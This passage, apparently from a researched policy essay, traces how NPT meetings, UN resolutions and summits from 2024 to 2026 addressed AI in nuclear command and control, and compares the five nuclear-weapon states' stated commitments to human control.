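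Rakhmetullin also issued a shorter paper of his own reflections, the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Towards 2026* (2024), numbered WP.43. Chairs have written such papers since 2017, and he hoped his would help states find common ground. Its twelve paragraphs don't mention AI, although his country belongs to the Stockholm Initiative. The paper doesn't cover risk reduction at all, so the omission is weak evidence of his view on AI.

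### What the papers are worth

None of these papers is binding. If a Review Conference adopts a final document by consensus, governments can hold each other to it as a political commitment. A Chair's summary doesn't have even that status. Rakhmetullin wrote in its first paragraph that it "is not agreed language nor does it reflect consensus". Russia wanted to limit the summary's status further and asked for a footnote, which, as Kuramitsu reports, rules out using the summary "as a basis for future work within the NPT review process". The meeting accepted the footnote after Austria, Germany, Mexico and the Netherlands had questioned it.

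Diplomats still use such texts. In 2023, Iran, supported by Russia and Syria, stopped the Chair's summary from becoming even a working paper, so that session ended with only a draft. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 NPT Preparatory Committee* still lists the draft among the outcome documents, and Egypt cited it a year later as a model for wording on the treaty banning nuclear weapons. A delegation that wants to raise AI again can likewise quote paragraph 23, and Russia can cite its footnote in reply.

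The closest earlier wording on technology is in the draft final document of the 2022 Review Conference. According to King's College London's *The Nuclear Order and Emerging Technologies*, the draft uses the word "technology" 27 times, but only one passage deals with how emerging technologies affect nuclear risk or disarmament. In that passage, which does not name AI, the nuclear-weapon States would have committed to "better understand and minimize vulnerabilities" from potentially disruptive technologies and cyber capacities, and to refrain from any related actions that could increase nuclear risks.

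The 2022 wording was stronger than paragraph 23 of the summary. Under it, a government that put an untested model into its warning system could have been accused of breaking its word, but the promise lapsed when Russia blocked the document. Paragraph 23 only records that some states would like further work. This doesn't mean that governments had retreated on AI in the meantime, because a draft final document sets out what states might promise, while a summary reports what they said.

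### Why AI got so little space

One explanation is that states gave the Chair little material on AI. Only three of the 44 working papers are known to raise the subject, and none contained a proposal on it as definite as ELN's proposal for a working group. This explains a lot, but not everything, because the Stockholm Initiative did make a proposal and it was dropped too.

The fight over disarmament took up the closing debate, but it only partly explains how the record treats AI. Many delegates were defending commitments from the conferences of 1995, 2000 and 2010, and AI had no agreed language to defend. But there is no sign that any government tried to weaken the summary's sentence on AI. The summary sets an objection from "other States parties" beside the no-first-use proposal, but none beside the sentence on AI.

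The Chair, Rakhmetullin, attributed views to "some" or "many" parties without giving a threshold for either word. The eleven sponsors of WP.16 and the six members of the New Agenda Coalition total fifteen states, because Ireland and Mexico belong to both groups, and the fourteen members of the Stockholm Initiative bring the total close to thirty. With 118 parties attending, either word could describe that number. A different word would have made the concern about AI look more widely shared, but would not have changed the request.

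Human control was probably left out of the summary because of where it was discussed. Rakhmetullin was summarising the committee's proceedings, but Bell made her case at a side event, and the governments behind the 2022 pledge had submitted no working paper on human control. To get it into the summary, a delegation would have had to raise it in a formal meeting or a working paper and make sure the Chair noticed.

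## Should the NPT deal with AI, and what has happened since?

*The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* (Rand, 2024) appeared on 19 August 2024, less than three weeks after the session closed. In it, Rand, a nuclear policy researcher at Stanford, urged diplomats to hesitate before taking up AI in official nuclear talks. Rand described a "seemingly unanimous" call in Geneva for more dialogue about AI, whose supporters hoped that a shared interest in avoiding AI accidents would get rival governments talking again. That description fits the side events better than the formal meetings, where Russia and China left AI out of their main statements.

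Rand's main worry was linkage, where a government refuses to move forward on one issue without progress on another. Russia was already refusing arms control talks, saying it couldn't separate them from its wider dispute with the West. A state that fears losing its missiles in a first strike might likewise refuse to discuss AI in its command system until its rival gave up the weapons that make fast, AI-assisted decisions seem necessary. That would make both problems harder to solve.

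She also thought vague talk would feed hype. If diplomats call AI revolutionary without saying which use they mean, governments may decide they are falling behind and rush to catch up.

Rand wanted a separate forum instead, modelled on the group of governmental experts that discusses autonomous weapons under a convention on conventional arms. Engineers and diplomats would start with narrow uses, such as AI that analyses satellite images to verify an agreement. The results could later feed into NPT meetings and the P5 process. The proposal is sensible, but Rand acknowledges that the group she used as a model had failed to agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Starting with satellite images would also delay discussion of the warning and advice systems that worry people most.

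Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, conceded that Rand had a point about consensus but still wanted the NPT to take up AI. The review process is a formal setting where states with and without nuclear weapons can examine the subject together, and she thought that avoiding it would leave the treaty out of date. She proposed starting with safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of civil nuclear programmes. The agency had more than 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites in 2021, and AI could cut the time inspectors spend reviewing the footage. Alvira and Rand largely agree on what to discuss first but disagree on which forum should discuss it.

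Alvira admits that many non-nuclear-weapon States dislike strengthening non-proliferation while disarmament makes no progress. Safeguards also mostly concern countries without nuclear weapons, so a deal on AI in inspections would require little of the governments that run nuclear warning systems.

The same gap affects a proposal in *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* (Schiff and Ashtakala, 2026), a commentary that the European Leadership Network published without adopting its views. It calls for the United States, the United Kingdom and France to join the Vienna Group of Ten, another group of NPT parties, in promoting civilian uses of AI. One idea is an "AI-Nuclear Safety Center" to train power plant operators in developing countries. That might win goodwill for the treaty, but it wouldn't give a president more time to check a warning.

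The P5 process is the obvious place to discuss command and control, since its five members own most of the systems. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), another commentary by an individual author, recommended that the five agree on a common agenda covering human control, communication about incidents and AI-generated assessments in warning systems. It argued that leaders must at least know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to challenge it and have time to disregard it. These conditions are a better test of human control than whether a human presses the button. The United States tried to bring AI into the P5 process in March 2023, but in July 2026 the Arms Control Association still found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on putting human control into practice. The process also excludes India and Pakistan.

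### From Seoul to the General Assembly

The next multilateral text on human control came from outside the NPT, at the September 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), hosted by South Korea. The summit's outcome document, the *Blueprint for Action*, repeated the 2022 three-power pledge almost word for word. South Korea later said that 63 states supported the document's call for human control. The Arms Control Association lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan among them, but records no endorsement by Russia or China.

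This partly supports Rand, because a separate forum produced in two days what the PrepCom had not in two weeks. But the three nuclear-weapon States that signed up already held that position. The summit took place after the PrepCom, and its wording came from the 2022 pledge.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi separately "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was real progress, because China had rejected an American formula on autonomous systems in bilateral talks that May. But the joint wording is narrower than the 2022 pledge, since it covers the decision and leaves out the actions that inform it. The bilateral talks had begun before the PrepCom, and nothing suggests that the session led to the agreement.

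At the third PrepCom, held in New York from 28 April to 9 May 2025, AI got far more attention than it had in Geneva in 2024. The Stockholm Initiative's new paper, WP.35, was the first dedicated NPT document on emerging technologies, according to Alvira. It called for awareness, dialogue and transparency, and covered ways that technology could help disarmament and verification. The group had proposed a dialogue on the same subject in Geneva, and now set out what it might cover.

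The African Group went further, expressing deep concern about "any attempt to integrate artificial intelligence applications to managing nuclear weapons" and demanding "full and meaningful human control" until states eliminate the weapons. Its objection to any integration would rule out much that the 2022 pledge permits. Brazil said that AI in nuclear command and control could be "profoundly destabilising" and could drive states to expand their arsenals.

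South Korea made the most practical proposal. It wanted the Review Conference to call on all five nuclear-weapon States to endorse the Seoul wording, which the Stockholm Initiative had also included in its paper. That wording came from a military AI summit and restated the 2022 pledge, so the proposal was in effect a request for Russia and China to make the same commitment.

China objected to the phrase "meaningful human control" in the chair's draft recommendations, calling it "poorly defined" and saying it had no internationally agreed definition. The objection was reasonable, because governments could argue for years over whether a warning officer who glances at a screen for three seconds has meaningful control. The revised draft dropped "meaningful" and said that the nuclear-weapon States "must reaffirm their commitment to maintain human control" over decisions on nuclear use. It also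 mentioned the benefits of new technologies, as El Salvador and others had asked. Reaching Critical Will reported that the session ended without adopting recommendations, so none of these changes took effect.

States then took up the subject at the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution over the objections of nuclear-armed states. Mexico introduced a draft resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and Egypt praised its leadership in the debate, according to a United Nations transcript. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* reported that "more delegations than ever" were worried about the issue in the First Committee, which handles disarmament. Mozambique warned there that software was "eroding human judgment at moments of potential crisis".

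The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23.

*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) includes one of the resolution's main paragraphs. It urges nuclear-weapon States that haven't yet done so to publish policies and doctrines that keep AI-equipped command systems under human control and oversight, and that affirm that "such systems will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution isn't binding, but it improves on a bare pledge by asking governments to say how they would put the principle into practice.

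The United States voted against the resolution even though it already had such a policy. Its vote doesn't imply support for automated launch, since a government can oppose a text because it dislikes other paragraphs or the principle of outside supervision. Russia's vote is easier to understand. In a comment to the UN in December 2024, it had called human control over AI weapons "an important constraint" but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements because they had no clear legal definition.

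Mexico, which led on the resolution, had also been behind the 2024 warnings, as a co-sponsor of WP.16 in Geneva and a member of the New Agenda Coalition. This shows a continuing interest, but not that the PrepCom produced the resolution, which asked for much more than either WP.16 or the coalition's 2024 paper.

China published a white paper on arms control in November 2025, between the 2025 PrepCom and the Review Conference. In the passage the Arms Control Association quotes, China says that humans should take "ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" should stay under human control. The passage doesn't refer specifically to nuclear weapons, and it has no apparent connection to the 2024 session.

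### The 2026 Review Conference

The conference ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026 in New York, with Vietnam's UN ambassador, Do Hung Viet, as president. He circulated a 13-page "zero draft" of the final document on 6 May, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). (Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, date the first draft to 28 April, which seems early for a text based on the general debate.)

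The zero draft called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. It also called for measures against risks from emerging technologies, including interference with command and control and "the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces". Entanglement means that the same systems serve both kinds of forces. If hackers attack a network that carries orders for both conventional air strikes and nuclear weapons, the victim may think someone is trying to disable its nuclear weapons.

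Many states supported the passage on human control, but several wanted an explicit requirement that humans control decisions on nuclear use. This request was reasonable, because control over a weapon can mean little more than locks and guards. Several also said the draft did too little about AI in command and control.

Sethi and Samudra report that the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea all backed some version of language on human control. Cambodia said that nobody can delegate a decision on nuclear use to an automated system. This group was much broader than the few delegations known to have raised AI in 2024.

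Russia objected that the reference was unnecessary. According to InDepthNews (2026), it was the only state to oppose the AI language in earlier drafts. Its objection is hard to reconcile with its own national report to the conference, in which it gave human involvement and judgment "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". Perhaps Russia saw no need to promise what it said it already did. It may also not have wanted other states to be able to quote the sentence against it. The phrase "full and effective" in a later draft also contained the kind of undefined adjectives Russia had rejected in 2024.

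The language stayed in the draft until the last two days. Viet's second revision, Rev.2, still called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and for steps to reduce the risks of AI. On 21 May he issued Rev.3, which cut the document from 93 operative paragraphs to 45. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) compares the texts and shows that Viet removed all explicit language on human control. He replaced it with one item in a list of risk-reduction topics, "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies".

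The surviving phrase resembles the dialogue on risks and uses that the Stockholm Initiative proposed in 2024, but it may have come from elsewhere, because other states had since asked for similar discussions. The human-control wording is less likely to have come from the 2024 Geneva session, because the Chair's summary of that session left the idea out and the 2025 draft recommendations included it.

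Other cuts in Rev.3 mattered for AI. Rev.2 had urged the nuclear-weapon States to keep the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and to set up agreements on notification and data exchange. Rev.3 only asked them to "explore voluntary measures". Lower alert levels leave more time to question a warning, so this change was arguably a bigger loss than the removal of the sentence on human control.

Viet circulated the last version, Rev.4, in the early hours of 22 May. It kept the reference to discussions but did not restore the language on human control. That afternoon he announced that there was no consensus and that he would not put the text forward. The most visible remaining dispute was over a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Kimball (2026) reported from New York, in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, that when Viet was asked who had blocked the document,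 he replied that nobody had. This was the third Review Conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

Rand was right to warn that the NPT would be a poor place to get an agreement. But AI didn't wreck the conference or harden the dispute over Iran, and Russia reportedly called the wording unnecessary rather than demanding something in exchange for it. The process she expected AI discussions to harm failed for older reasons. Her separate forum might have produced better technical work, but any agreement that included Russia would still have needed Russia's consent.

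Sethi and Samudra conclude, more harshly, that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use as a bargaining chip. This goes beyond the evidence, because only Russia is known to have opposed the wording on human control, and the American and French national reports to the same conference supported such control. The other nuclear-armed states do share some blame for accepting the wording's removal. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the United States said at the close that it had been "prepared to join" Rev.4, which no longer included the wording.

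The conference also failed to adopt a potentially useful procedure. Under Rev.3, each nuclear-weapon State would have faced a session on its national report at Review Conferences, with the UN collecting questions from other parties beforehand. Those parties could have asked Russia what "decisive" meant, or the United States which software counts as informing the president. On the last day, the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process as a separate decision, and Japan agreed. China called this "selective", Russia also rejected it, and Viet found no consensus.

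### Where the five stand

Talks on military AI continued outside the NPT. States and civil society groups met in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. General Assembly resolution 80/58 had set up the meeting, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, called the first such gathering under UN auspices. Kimball judged the exchange inconclusive. In July he proposed a standing group of government experts to which nuclear-armed states would report on AI in their command systems. The group would resemble Rand's forum but address the subject she wanted to postpone. Kimball also wanted states to keep early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority, a rule that engineers could test.

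By July 2026 all five nuclear-weapon States had made some statement in favour of human control, according to the Arms Control Association. The statements differ a good deal in what they cover.

| State | Latest main statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National report, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | Seoul *Blueprint for Action*, September 2024 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
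| France | National report for the 2026 conference, recalling the 2022 pledge | The same actions as in the British commitment |
| Russia | National report for the 2026 conference | Human judgment in "the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's leaders |
| China | Statement with the United States, November 2024; white paper, November 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons; human control of "relevant weapons systems" in general |

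Russia's written position has changed the most. Its main disarmament statement in July 2024 did not mention AI. Two years later, Russia called human involvement "an immutable constant" in its national report. But it made this statement alone and in its own words, and resisted including similar words in a shared document. China rejected the American formula but has since accepted a narrower one. Neither country has made a commitment as specific as the Western one about the information and advice a leader receives before the decision.

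The American policy continued under the Trump administration, which promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases". Congress had already declared that AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Meanwhile, the military is using more AI. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. He was describing the command as a whole, so his testimony doesn't show that an AI model is part of the warning chain.
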